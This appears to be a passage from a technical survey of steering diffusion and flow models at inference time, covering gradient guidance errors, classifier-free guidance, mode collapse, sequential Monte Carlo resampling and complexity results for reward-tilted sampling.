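Neither shortcut works with a pass/fail test. The test's value changes only at the boundary of the allowed set, so its gradient is zero at any ending off the boundary. Exact guidance avoids this because it averages the test over endings before differentiating. In the x ≥ 1 example, raising y slightly makes slightly more of the endings pass, so the average has a nonzero gradient. A sampler that differentiates at each ending first only averages zeros. Engineers can replace the test with a smooth penalty, such as how deeply a path cuts into an obstacle. This provides a gradient but turns the conditional target into a tilted one,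 which does not strictly enforce the constraint.

### Overshooting a known target

Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculated the error from drawing only a few endings. In their simplest case, the base distribution is normal with variance σ² and the reward is −(x − a)², which peaks at a. The tilted target is then also normal, with variance σ² / (1 + 2λσ²) and a mean that lies a fraction 2λσ² / (1 + 2λσ²) of the way from the base mean to the peak.

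With one ending per step and very small steps, the guided samples are normal too, but the mean moves by the fraction

√(πλσ²) exp(−λσ²) erfi(√(λσ²)),

where erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard function that grows very quickly. The fraction of variance left is exp(−2λσ²). The table compares the two.

| λσ² | Mean moved, exact | Mean moved, one ending | Variance kept, exact | Variance kept, one ending |
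|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 19% | 83% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 72% | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 33% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 128% | 20% | 2% |

Weak guidance is therefore nearly correct. At λσ² = 1, however, the mean overshoots the reward's peak, and moving further lowers both the reward and the plausibility of the samples.

With a standard normal base p, a reward that peaks at 3 and λ = 1, the tilted target has a mean of 2, an average reward of −1.33 and a KL divergence from p of 2.2 nats. One-ending guidance gives a mean of 3.23, an average reward of −0.19 and a divergence of 5.8 nats. It gains reward by moving much further from p than the target does, so it scores worse on the KL-regularised objective, at −6.0 compared with −3.5 for the target. This is reward hacking caused by the estimator alone, since the reward is exactly what the user wants and the base model is perfect. A wrong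 reward can also cause hacking.

The error comes from taking the average and the logarithm in the wrong order. With a single ending, the average push is the gradient of the expected reward, λ E[r(x) | y]. The exact push is the gradient of log E[exp(λ r(x)) | y]. If x̂ is the clean estimate and v is the variance of the endings still possible from y, then, apart from constants,

- the one-ending push follows the gradient of −λ (x̂ − a)²;
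- the exact push follows the gradient of −λ (x̂ − a)² / (1 + 2λv).

The denominator weakens exact guidance at the beginning, when v is large and many endings are still possible, whereas one-ending guidance acts at full strength throughout. The expression −λ (x̂ − a)² is also the reward at the clean estimate, so clean-estimate guidance has the same overshoot and loss of variance in this setting.

Following the model's deterministic path to one endpoint doesn't solve the problem either. Dandapanthula and Boffi analysed flow map reward guidance, a 2026 method by Huang and others that does this. At λ = σ² = 1, it moves the mean 96% of the way to the peak without overshooting, but it keeps only 0.2% of the variance.

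More endings help surprisingly little. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that going from one ending to k endings moves the guided samples by at most a constant times √(log k). The average push changes by a weighted average of k random deviations, which cannot exceed the largest deviation. For k standard normal draws, the expected maximum is at most √(2 log k), which is 2.0 for k = 8 and 3.7 for k = 1,000. The error in the one-ending push, however, grows in proportion to the distance between the clean estimate and the peak. A few extra endings therefore cannot correct the error far from the peak, where strong steering has to begin.

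### Reward damping

The missing denominator also suggests a remedy, which Dandapanthula and Boffi call reward damping. It replaces the constant λ with

λ / (1 + 2λv),

so the strength starts low and rises as the endings become more certain. With λ = σ² = 1, it starts at one third, reaches one half midway through generation and ends at 1. For a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction, damping reproduces the tilted target exactly and needs no extra calls to the network. Real data has no single σ, so the user has to tune it.

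Lowering λ by a constant factor is not enough to match the target distribution. In the example with variance 1, using λ = 0.44 instead of 1 matches the target's mean but leaves 41% of the original variance rather than the target's 33%.

The formulas also assume that the sampler adds enough noise along the way for the starting noise to carry no information about the finished sample. The required amount becomes infinite at the first step, so practical samplers add less. With less noise, guidance moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance, even with an exact lookahead function. The two errors partly cancel when the sampler uses one ending, but no practical noise schedule recovers the tilted target.

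### Choosing between separate clusters

Damping rescales the push, so it can't help when the push is zero. Suppose the base distribution has two equal clusters, centred at −5 and 5, and the reward is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. At λ = 5, the tilted target puts 99.3% of its probability in the positive cluster. But the reward is flat on both sides of zero, so its gradient is zero at every ending the sampler draws, and so is the push. Guidance therefore leaves 50% of the probability in each cluster for any finite number of endings. In Dandapanthula and Boffi's simulation, 50.2% of guided samples were positive.

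Endings in the positive cluster score higher, and these scores are available to the sampler, but guidance uses only the slope of the reward at each ending. Sequential Monte Carlo can correct guidance because it uses the scores to weight its particles.

Best-of-N also uses the scores. The chance that at least one of N independent runs ends in the positive cluster is 1 − 2^(−N), or 75% for two runs, 94% for four and 99.6% for eight. The simulations gave 74.0%, 93.1% and 99.6%. This chance does not depend on λ, so best-of-N finds the better cluster without reproducing the target's proportions. At λ = 0.5, the tilted target puts only 62% of its probability in the positive cluster, but best-of-8 would still choose a sample from that cluster 99.6% of the time.

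The exact 50/50 split depends on the flat reward. When Dandapanthula and Boffi used a smooth, bump-shaped reward instead, guided samples leaned towards the correct cluster. But a state already heading for one cluster still rarely produces an ending in another, so a distant cluster has almost no effect on few-ending guidance, however high its reward. Under exact guidance, by contrast, its influence grows exponentially with its reward. Probably no efficient method handles every case, since Moitra and others proved that exact tilting is NP-hard for certain quadratic rewards.

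### Tests on a checkerboard and on images

Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested guidance on a two-dimensional checkerboard with 18 filled squares, where rejection sampling gives exact samples for comparison. The reward was a smooth bump around one point, with λ = 10, and they drew 5,000 samples for each method. The variance, summed over the two directions, was 0.46 for the exact samples, 1.93 for guidance with one ending and 1.40 with eight. Guided samples were far too spread out, the opposite of what happens with a single bell curve, and many stayed in distant squares that the tilted target leaves almost empty. Combining damping with best-of-N brought the samples visibly closer to the target.

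The image experiments used FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. One reward measured how blue the picture was. Ordinary guidance washed the orange out of a fox's fur, while damped guidance kept the fox orange and turned its sweater and the background blue. Another reward measured how much brighter one corner was than the rest of the picture. Ordinary guidance raised this reward by removing a welder from the scene, while damped guidance kept the welder.

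These examples fit the theory, but they are largely qualitative. They come from a few prompts with four images per setting, and the images were not compared quantitatively with the tilted target. The sampler also rescales each gradient to the same length before applying it, so λ does not have quite the same meaning as in the formulas.

The study reports numbers for one image task, generating a picture of a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The reward came from asking a vision-language model whether the sign was clearly legible. The table gives the average probability of a "yes" over 20 images per method.

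| Method | Single image | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, one ending | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Guidance, eight endings | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Damped guidance | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Ordinary guidance lowered the score it was supposed to raise. Reward hacking usually produces a high proxy score with poor quality, but here the proxy score fell too, although Dandapanthula and Boffi describe the result as reward hacking. Damping did better than ordinary guidance, though its lead over no guidance is within the margin of error. When there were 16 images to choose from, the four methods performed almost equally. Most of the improvement came from trying different starting noise, which supports the theory that guidance is poor at moving samples between clusters.

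### Classifier-free guidance

The most widely used form of guidance steers towards a class or text prompt, c, instead of an explicit reward. In the original version, a classifier trained on noisy images estimates p(c | y), the probability of the class given the noisy state. This probability is the lookahead function, because it is the average of p(c | x) over the possible endings x. With a perfect classifier, adding ∇ log p(c | y) therefore samples exactly from p(x | c).

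Real classifiers are less reliable. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) found that different classifiers produced entirely different paths from noise to sample, and that a linear one left a substantial share of samples in the wrong class. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, removes the need for a classifier by training one network both with and without the condition. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores is ∇ log p(c | y).

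Users usually multiply this difference by a strength λ greater than 1, which gives sharper images that match the prompt better. The sampler then follows

λ ∇ log p(y | c) + (1 − λ) ∇ log p(y).

Guidance was meant to sample from a distribution proportional to p(x) p(c | x)^λ, which is the tilted target for the reward log p(c | x). The lookahead function for that target is E[p(c | x)^λ | y], which raises p(c | x) to the power λ before averaging over x given y. Guidance instead uses p(c | y)^λ, which takes the average first. The two are equal when λ = 1 or when no noise is left, but they generally differ.

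*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry et al., 2024) proves that the difference affects the samples. In its clearest example, two classes occupy separate intervals, so p(c | x) is 1 for every member of the chosen class, and the tilted target is the ordinary class distribution at every strength λ. But noise blurs the boundary between the classes, so p(c | y) keeps rising as the noisy state y moves away from the other class. Guidance multiplies that slope by λ, and at large λ nearly all samples end up near the far edge of the chosen interval.

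They proved a similar result for two overlapping bell curves with variance 1, centred at −1 and 1. For large λ, nearly all guided samples lie beyond √(λ − 1). The peak of the tilted target also moves outwards, but only to about half the logarithm of λ.

Network errors can leave samples outside the data's range. Without these errors, a strongly guided path goes past the edge of the data and then returns. Few training examples lie out there, so the network's local errors can be large enough to prevent the return even when its average error is small. For any nonzero average error, Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a case in which sufficiently strong guidance sends nearly all samples outside the range.

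Their proofs cover one-dimensional distributions, and their experiments on real images support only part of this account. On handwritten digits, high strengths produced the swing out and back, and the best-looking images came from λ = 4, the highest tested strength that did not cause the swing. The swing did not appear on ImageNet photographs. Quality there seemed best at λ = 5, and higher strengths produced out-of-range pixel values and visible distortions.

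The result also depends on the sampler. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed that DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which is deterministic, give different distributions under the same guidance. Neither is the tilted target. For a sampler with added noise and very small steps, they proved that guidance is equivalent to alternating two operations:

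1. A DDIM step denoises towards the ordinary class distribution, p(x | c).
2. A Langevin step moves the noisy state towards p(y | c)^γ p(y)^(1−γ), for a suitable exponent γ.

Sampling goes wrong because the Langevin step sharpens the noisy distribution, whereas correct sampling would sharpen the distribution of finished samples and then add noise, which gives a different result. The sampler also takes only a short Langevin step at each noise level, so it may not reach even the distribution that the step aims at.

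### Mode collapse

Samples from classifier-free guidance also become less varied as the guidance strength increases. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived a formula for this in a simplified model. They assume that the conditional distribution has several clusters and the unconditional one is a single bell curve, because unconditional image models are usually much worse than conditional ones in practice. In this model, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each cluster from the unconditional average and favours samples close to the one produced by starting from zero noise.

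For example, suppose the conditional distribution has equal clusters at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the unconditional distribution is a standard normal. At λ = 3, the tilted target has clusters centred at −9 and 9. Under the formula from Pfrommer and colleagues, the right-hand guided cluster has a median of 8.1 and is wider than the target's. The pull towards the zero-noise sample has a limit, so the distribution does not collapse to a point however large λ becomes.

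The test of the collapse's direction used FLUX-Klein-9B, an image model, with prompts that gave two kinds of picture about equally often at λ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. Each prompt was run with 512 starting noises, and the zero-noise image was approximated by removing the coarse patterns from the noise. As λ increased, more pictures matched the zero-noise image, although some of the other kind remained.

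If both kinds fit the prompt equally well, the tilted target would keep their original ratio, so the shift is an error. Equal fit seems likely for the direction a subject faces. It is less clear for flower colour, which Pfrommer and colleagues also tested, because the prompt may favour one colour. The model behind the formula also assumes that the unconditional distribution and every conditional cluster have the same covariance, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

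The pull towards a central sample is compatible with the drift to the edge that Chidambaram and colleagues found, because the two analyses make different assumptions about the unconditional model. In the two-interval example, that model represents both classes perfectly, while here it misses most of the structure. Both find that guidance produces outputs in different proportions from those of the tilted target.

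### Guidance without gradients

Classifier-free guidance also works for masked diffusion models of text, which start with every token hidden and reveal them in random order. It combines the conditional and unconditional rates of revealing each token, raised to the same powers λ and 1 − λ, instead of adding gradients. In *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models*, He, Rojas and Tao (2025) solved the equations for one and two tokens, assuming a perfect network and no error from step size.

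With one token, guidance samples exactly from the tilted target, because there is no partial output for the sampler to weight incorrectly. If the classes also share no tokens, the result is the ordinary class distribution at every guidance strength, and samples do not drift toward the edge of the class. With two tokens, guidance generally does not sample exactly from the target, because the sampler has to choose one token before the other is determined.

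Suppose the chosen class produces the text A1 half the time, and B1 and B2 a quarter of the time each. The only other class is equally common and always produces B2. Only the chosen class produces A1 and B1, so the tilted target keeps A1 twice as likely as B1 for every λ. At λ = 2, a sampler that reveals the letter first picks A three times as often as B, because two thirds of all texts beginning with B belong to the other class. Once it has also revealed the number, A1 is 3.6 times as likely as B1. If the sampler reveals the number first, A1 stays twice as likely as B1. Averaged over the random order, A1 is about 2.6 times as likely as B1.

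## Can resampling recover the right distribution, and at what cost?

Guidance leaves samples in the wrong proportions partly because it uses only the slope of the reward, not its value. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) uses the value to weight its parallel samples, or particles, and periodically replaces low-weight particles with copies of high-weight ones. With enough particles, the samples follow the tilted or conditional target even when the guidance is poor, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the target's divergence from the base distribution.

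### How the weights correct a poor proposal

Let y_T be the initial pure noise, y_(T−1) to y_1 the intermediate noisy states, and y_0 = x the finished sample. The user chooses a proposal q, the rule for taking the next step, which can be the base model's own step or a guided one. The user also chooses an estimate ĥ of the lookahead function, which is the average exponentiated reward over the finished samples still possible from a noisy state. The estimate needs to be exact only at the last step, where ĥ(x) = exp(λ r(x)), or 1_C(x) for a hard constraint.

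Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, set out the procedure for diffusion models:

1. Draw K particles of pure noise and weight each by ĥ(y_T).
2. Resample by drawing K particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight. A good particle may receive several copies and a poor one none.
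3. Move every particle one step with the proposal.
4. Give each particle the incremental weight [p(y_(t−1) | y_t) / q(y_(t−1) | y_t)] × [ĥ(y_(t−1)) / ĥ(y_t)].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the particles are finished samples.

Many samplers resample only when the weights have become uneven. At other steps, they multiply each particle's old weight by its new one. They measure unevenness by the effective sample size, 1 / Σ wᵢ², where the weights wᵢ sum to one. It equals the number of particles, K, when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. A common rule is to resample when it drops below K/2.

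The first factor in the incremental weight corrects the proposal. If guidance makes a step twice as likely as it was under the base model, the factor is one half. The second factor rises when the particle's prospects improve. Multiplying all the weights along a path makes every intermediate ĥ cancel, because each appears once on top and once underneath. What remains is

[p(path) / q(path)] × exp(λ r(x)).

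Errors in q and ĥ therefore don't change the target and affect only how uneven the weights become. If the lookahead function were exact, and the proposal and starting noise matched it, a single particle would be an exact sample from the target.

The earlier example had two equal clusters and a reward of 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Gradient guidance could not favour the positive cluster, while best-of-8 almost always chose it. With λ = 0.5, SMC gives positive samples a weight of 1.65 and negative ones a weight of 1. Drawing one of eight particles in proportion to these weights gives a positive sample 61% of the time, close to the target's 62%.

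### What "exact" means with a few particles

Wu and colleagues prove that the weighted particles converge to the target as K grows. The proof needs regularity conditions on the proposals and weights, but no assumption about how accurate ĥ is. In two-dimensional tests with known answers, their squared error fell in proportion to 1/K, while the error of gradient guidance stayed large no matter how many samples they drew.

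The theorem gives no error bound for a particular K. It also takes the trained model as given, so the particles converge to a target that includes the model's mistakes.

Resampling can fail completely when there are few particles. The robot policy goes left 30% of the time, through the centre 60% and right 10%. If the centre is blocked, and four particles follow the base model's own steps and are resampled once their routes are settled, all four are in the blocked route 13% of the time (0.6⁴). Every weight is then zero, so there is no valid particle to copy.

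If at least one particle is allowed, a randomly chosen survivor goes left 75% of the time and right 25%, which exactly matches the conditional target. But the four particles after resampling are not independent. In 35% of runs only one particle is allowed, and resampling turns it into four copies. Among runs with any survivor, 63% end with no particle on the right, compared with 32% for four independent draws from the target. This doesn't matter if only one motion is needed, but anyone using the four particles to see which options exist will often miss one.

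Rare constraints are harder. If the allowed set has probability 0.001, 64 independent draws all miss it 94% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. SMC improves on this only if its intermediate weights favor promising particles early. Suppose a particle has to pass three checkpoints, each with a one-in-ten chance, so the overall chance is still 0.001. About six of the 64 particles survive each checkpoint, and resampling copies them back up to 64. The chance of losing all the particles at some checkpoint is then about 0.35%.

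### Where SMC beats best-of-N

Wu and colleagues built the Twisted Diffusion Sampler on this procedure. In their method, ĥ is the exponentiated reward at the clean estimate, and the proposal follows its gradient. With one particle, the method is ordinary gradient guidance. On handwritten digits, most guided samples for the class "7" did not look like a seven, while 64 particles gave nearly perfect accuracy. That accuracy was measured with the same classifier that supplied the weights, so it is a lenient test. Weighting the guided samples without resampling did about as well for the same K.

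In a harder test, Wu and colleagues designed proteins that hold a given functional fragment in place. With eight particles, their sampler had the higher success rate on 11 of 24 problems. RFdiffusion, a model trained for the task, had the higher rate on another 11, and both failed on the remaining two. The sampler did best on short proteins. Wu and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the underlying models, since theirs produces fewer usable long proteins even without steering.

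Resampling can steer a diffusion model without gradients. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes Feynman–Kac steering, which usually draws proposals from the base model and steers through the weights. The intermediate weights, called potentials, can be any sequence whose product along a path is exp(λ r(x)). One choice weights a particle by how much its reward has improved since the last check. Another uses the highest reward the particle has reached so far, and the final potential divides out the excess.

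All valid potentials lead to the same distribution as the number of particles grows, but they behave differently with four particles. The "highest so far" potential produced better images but less varied particles than the "improvement" potential. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because the final correction cannot restore a particle that resampling has removed.

The table compares Feynman–Kac steering with best-of-4 on GenEval, a test of whether images match their prompts. The reward was ImageReward, a model of human preferences.

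| Image model | Unsteered | Best of 4 | Feynman–Kac, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Most of the gain comes from having four images to choose from. The scores are also weak evidence about the tilted target, because they are for the highest-reward particle in each run, which is not a draw from that target. Using λ = 10 is itself close to pure maximisation, because a one-point difference in ImageReward, which runs from −2 to 2, then changes the odds between two images by a factor of about 22,000.

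SMC has a much clearer advantage when the property is rare. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, steered a small text diffusion model towards toxic text. The unsteered model produced toxic text 0.3% of the time. Best-of-N raised the rate to 2.2%, and ordinary SMC raised it to 25%. Partial texts evidently contain enough information about toxicity for SMC to choose which ones to continue.

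Their own method, nested SMC, reached 39%. Each particle draws several candidate next steps from the base model, scores them by their estimated prospects, keeps one with probability proportional to its score, and uses the average score as its weight. Four particles with eight candidates each require testing 32 candidates per step, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation. The advantage shrank when the classifier scored 300 tokens instead of 50, with ordinary SMC reaching 29% and nested SMC 30%. A variant that looks ahead before resampling, so that copies of one particle can have different next steps, still reached 47%.

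The exactness of SMC depends on correct weights. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues found that an algorithm in an earlier tutorial, also labelled nested SMC, left out the denominator ĥ(y_t). Without it, the intermediate terms don't cancel, and the samples stay biased even with infinitely many particles.

### The weighted equation for diffusion and flow

With very small steps, an equation for the density of the weighted particles replaces the list of steps. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, write it as

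∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρ v) + (σ²/2) Δρ + ρ (g − E[g]),

where ρ is the density and t runs from noise to data.

- The term −∇·(ρ v) describes particles moving with velocity v. Density falls wherever more particles flow out than in.
- The term (σ²/2) Δρ describes random noise of strength σ, which flattens peaks and fills in dips.
- The term ρ (g − E[g]) describes the weights. Each particle's log-weight grows at rate g, so density rises where g is above average. Subtracting the average keeps the total probability at one.

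To build a sampler, Skreta and colleagues choose a path of distributions from noise to the target and work out how the density must change along it. The motion v and the noise σ account for as much of that change as possible, and g accounts for the rest. For classifier-free guidance at strength λ, the log-weight grows at the rate

(σ²/2) λ(λ − 1) ‖∇ log p(y | c) − ∇ log p(y)‖².

This is zero at λ = 1, where guidance was already exact. At higher strengths, it gives more weight to particles where the conditional and unconditional scores differ most. The sampler needs no extra network calls because it already has both scores.

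Flow models raise a difficulty because they have no noise term. Two copies of a particle would follow the same path and finish as identical samples, so resampling could only reduce variety. The solution uses the identity

(σ²/2) Δρ = ∇·(ρ (σ²/2) ∇ log ρ).

The spreading caused by noise exactly offsets a drift of (σ²/2) ∇ log ρ towards higher density, so a sampler can add both without changing ρ at any time. The noise then separates the copies made by resampling. When the flow starts from Gaussian noise, the score of the base model can be computed from the learned velocity. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) lets the user move particles with either the deterministic step or the stochastic one.

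The corrections bring samples closer to a known target. Skreta and colleagues trained a model of 13 interacting atoms at one temperature and sampled at a lower one, which means raising the density to a power. At the lowest temperature they tabulate, adding weights to one sampler cut the Wasserstein error in the distances between atoms from 0.189 to 0.048 and the error in energy from 14.7 to 6.3. With a second noise setting, the error in the distances fell from 0.108 to 0.047, but the energy error rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.0.

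Images were harder. When they applied the weights unchanged to SDXL, all the images in a batch came out nearly identical, even in large batches, so they ran a separate batch of 64 for each image. In a second approach, they scaled down the log-weights and resampled during only part of the generation, which produced about 16 distinct images from a batch of 1,024. Scaling down the log-weights increases variety but changes the target distribution. Both approaches followed prompts better than ordinary guidance, scoring 0.27 and 0.28 on GenEval against 0.16, but the test used only eight prompts, and both approaches used 64 particles per image.

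### Lost ancestry

Near-identical batches are a sign of weight degeneracy, in which a few particles hold almost all the weight. Resampling evens out the weights by copying particles, but the copies share ancestors. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi et al., 2026) shows that even when 16 particles have equal weights, one round of resampling with independent draws leaves only 10.3 lineages on average. With K particles, the chance that two of them still have different ancestors after m rounds is (1 − 1/K)^m, which is 4% for K = 16 and m = 50. Particles that share an early ancestor can still differ, because new noise separates them after each copy, but they inherit everything that was settled before they split.

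The effective sample size cannot detect this, because it depends only on the current weights. Resampling makes all the weights equal, which resets the effective sample size to its maximum regardless of the particles' ancestry. It can also be at its maximum when the sampler has missed the best region. In the two-cluster example, all four particles start in the negative cluster 6% of the time. Their rewards are then equal, so the effective sample size is 4, the maximum.

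*Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors* (Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch in a 256-dimensional problem with a known answer, using 256 particles. The last row of the table shows the paper's own method, which needs no resampling.

| Method | Effective sample size / K | Error in the mean | Wasserstein distance from target (sliced) |
|---|---|---|---|
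| Correctors, no resampling | 0.006 | 7.59 | 0.68 |
| Correctors, resampling below K/2 | 0.77 | 4.49 | 0.31 |
| Correctors, resampling every step | 1.00 | 3.69 | 0.26 |
| Interacting particle guidance | – | 0.84 | 0.09 |

Resampling helped, but a perfect effective sample size went with an error more than four times that of the best method.

Their protein test was to infer a protein's shape from some of the distances between its parts. These distances don't depend on which way the protein faces, so correct samples should face in random directions, with an average angle of 126.5 degrees between them. With 16 particles, the correctors produced samples with an average angle of 0.6 degrees between them, and every sample in a run was practically the same structure in the same orientation.

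### Keeping particles different

Interacting particle guidance avoids copying. It gives each particle an extra velocity, chosen to cancel the weight term in the equation above, so that the particles keep nearly equal weights. The exact velocity is intractable to compute, so the method approximates it at each step by solving K equations in K unknowns, which takes almost no time when K is small. On the proteins, the better of its two versions gave an average angle of 126.9 degrees. For all 15 proteins, it produced at least one structure that passed a standard design check, while the correctors did so for 7.

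On photographs with a missing half, the collapsed samples scored slightly better on average than the varied ones, but the best of the 16 varied samples was clearly closer to the original. Average quality can also hide a collapse. Kalaivanan and colleagues acknowledge that their particles may fail to cross between separate clusters when the reward gradient is weak, a limitation shared by ordinary guidance.

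Ahmadi and colleagues still resample, but less aggressively. They work with text diffusion models that solve mathematics and programming problems, where an unpromising start can still lead to the right answer. Their method, LP-SMC, returns particles with unequal weights, the largest at most about 5.8 times the smallest. Before resampling, it also raises any weight below 1/K of the highest to that level. Returning unequal weights preserves the target on average, but raising the low weights alters it by an amount they bound.

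With 16 particles on a set of school mathematics problems, the model Dream-7B ended with an average of 1.06 surviving lineages under ordinary resampling and 4.36 under LP-SMC. LP-SMC also raised the share of problems with at least one correct particle from 78.5% to 89.9%. That share rose in all 12 settings tested. The accuracy of the final chosen answer rose in 11, but about half of those differences were too small to be certain. A different remedy, which only makes the draws more even, preserved more lineages for another model but did not increase the share of problems solved.

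Evidence from text is mixed. When Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model towards fluency, the proportion of distinct words fell from 57% without steering to 54% with best-of-4 and 52% with Feynman–Kac steering. With a reward for grammatical acceptability, it was 59% with Feynman–Kac steering and 57% with best-of-4. They kept only the best text from each run, so these figures measure variety between runs and miss any duplication within one. Separate runs reliably give independent outputs, but each output then requires running a whole population.

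### How the cost grows

If the sampler uses the base model's own steps and weights only the finished samples, SMC reduces to importance sampling. Wu and colleagues cite Chatterjee and Diaconis's result that the required number of particles grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the base distribution. For a hard constraint, that divergence is −log Z, so the required number is of order 1/Z, as in rejection sampling.

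Resampling needs many more particles in higher dimensions. The earlier example, with a standard normal base and a reward of −(x − 3)², had a divergence of 2.2 nats at λ = 1, which requires roughly nine particles. If the output consists of ten independent numbers, each with the same base and reward, the divergence is ten times as large and resampling requires about four billion particles.

Better steering proposals can keep the computation low even when the event is rare. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) compares the steered sampler's paths with those that exact guidance would produce. Without resampling, the effective sample size as a fraction of K approaches 1 / (1 + χ²), where χ² measures the mismatch between the two sets of paths, so the fraction is close to 1 when the steering is accurate. If the starting noise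 partly determines the finished sample, even ideal steps leave some error, because the particles also need a better starting distribution.

Their method, DireSMC, can handle the pass/fail tests on which gradient guidance fails. It steers with a smooth reward, then uses the weights to remove that reward's influence and restore the hard constraint. It also estimates the event's probability, which for a hard constraint is the coverage Z. They applied it in a climate model to hot and dry extremes in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. For events with probabilities from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, it was 9 to 1,413 times faster than independent sampling.

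The probability estimate is unbiased for any number of particles, however bad the steering, but this only means that its average over many runs is right. A single run can be far off. Plain counting is also unbiased, yet with 64 independent draws and an event of probability 0.001, 94% of runs give an estimate of zero, and the others give at least 0.016, about 16 times the true probability.

### Which rewards allow efficient sampling

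Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) show in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* that whether a better algorithm can avoid the exponential computation depends on the shape of the reward. They assume that the sampler can query the base model's exact score at every noise level, and they ask whether it can get close to the tilted target in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

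Linear rewards, r(x) = v·x, are always easy. If the noisy state is √(1 − s²) times the clean sample plus noise of standard deviation s, the tilted target's score at y is

v / √(1 − s²) + score(y + s² v / √(1 − s²)),

where "score" is the base model's own score at that noise level. The sampler queries the network at a shifted point and adds a constant push. It needs no lookahead estimate and no particles.

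Positive quadratic rewards favour samples far from zero in certain directions. Sampling from the tilted distribution is tractable when the number of directions, called the rank, is small. Because exp(z²/2) is the average of exp(ξz) over a standard normal ξ, a quadratic tilt is a mixture of linear tilts, which the sampler can already handle. The running time is exponential in the rank, and the problem is intractable if the rank is unrestricted.

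Negative quadratic rewards favour samples in which some quantity is close to a chosen value, as when a reconstruction has to match a measurement. Moitra and colleagues prove that sampling with these rewards is intractable in the worst case, even at rank one, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

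For a list a of d integers, let the base distribution choose d signs by tossing fair coins. The signs x assign each integer to one of two groups, and a·x is the difference between the groups' sums. The reward is −(d + 5)(a·x)², which is 0 for an equal split and −(d + 5) or less for any other assignment. There are only 2^d assignments, so all the unequal ones together have less than 1/200 of the weight of a single equal split. A sampler for the tilted target would therefore almost always find an equal split if one exists.

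The base distribution in this proof is very simple, so the difficulty comes entirely from the steering. The equivalent hard constraint, a·x = 0, is a single linear equation. Projection finds a solution in one step, but that solution generally has coordinates other than +1 and −1, which the base model never produces. Finding a solution that the base model could produce can be intractable.

The proof requires rewards with exponentially large coefficients. It does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the coefficients, although Moitra and colleagues think one is unlikely to exist. It is also a worst-case result, so particular negative rewards can still be easy. The effect of errors in the score is still open.

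*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends the positive results to convex (upward-curving) rewards that depend on only k linear features of the sample. The algorithm covers the reward with tangent planes, samples from the corresponding mixture of linear tilts, and corrects the result by rejection sampling. It needs up to (1 + 4LR)^k planes, where L is the reward's steepness and R is the range of the features. When LR = 5, the limit is 21 planes for one feature and about four million for five.

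| Reward | Sampling from the tilted target |
|---|---|
| Linear | Polynomial time |
| Positive quadratic, low rank | Polynomial time for a fixed rank, exponential in the rank |
| Convex function of k linear features | Polynomial in the sample's dimension, exponential in k |
| Positive quadratic, unrestricted rank | Intractable in the worst case |
| Negative quadratic, even rank one | Intractable in the worst case, with exponentially large coefficients |

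SMC's guarantee is consistent with these results, because it sets no limit on how many particles convergence takes.

Changing the target can make the hard cases easy. Moitra and colleagues also consider penalising the Wasserstein distance from p instead of the KL divergence. The best policy then draws a sample x from the base model and moves it to the point y that maximises r(y) minus λ times the squared distance from x to y. (Here a larger λ means staying closer to p.) This is efficient for every concave reward, including the negative quadratics. If the reward is zero on the allowed set and minus infinity elsewhere, this policy projects the finished sample onto that set.

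Like projection, the Wasserstein version can move samples to where the base distribution has low density. In the paper's example, the base distribution has two equal clusters centred at −2 and 2, and the reward is −0.15(x − 2)². The KL version keeps both clusters and gives the right-hand one about 89% of the probability. The Wasserstein version moves each sample halfway towards 2, so half of them end up around 0, where the base density is about 30 times lower than at the centre of either cluster.

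## Does masking forbidden tokens distort a language model?

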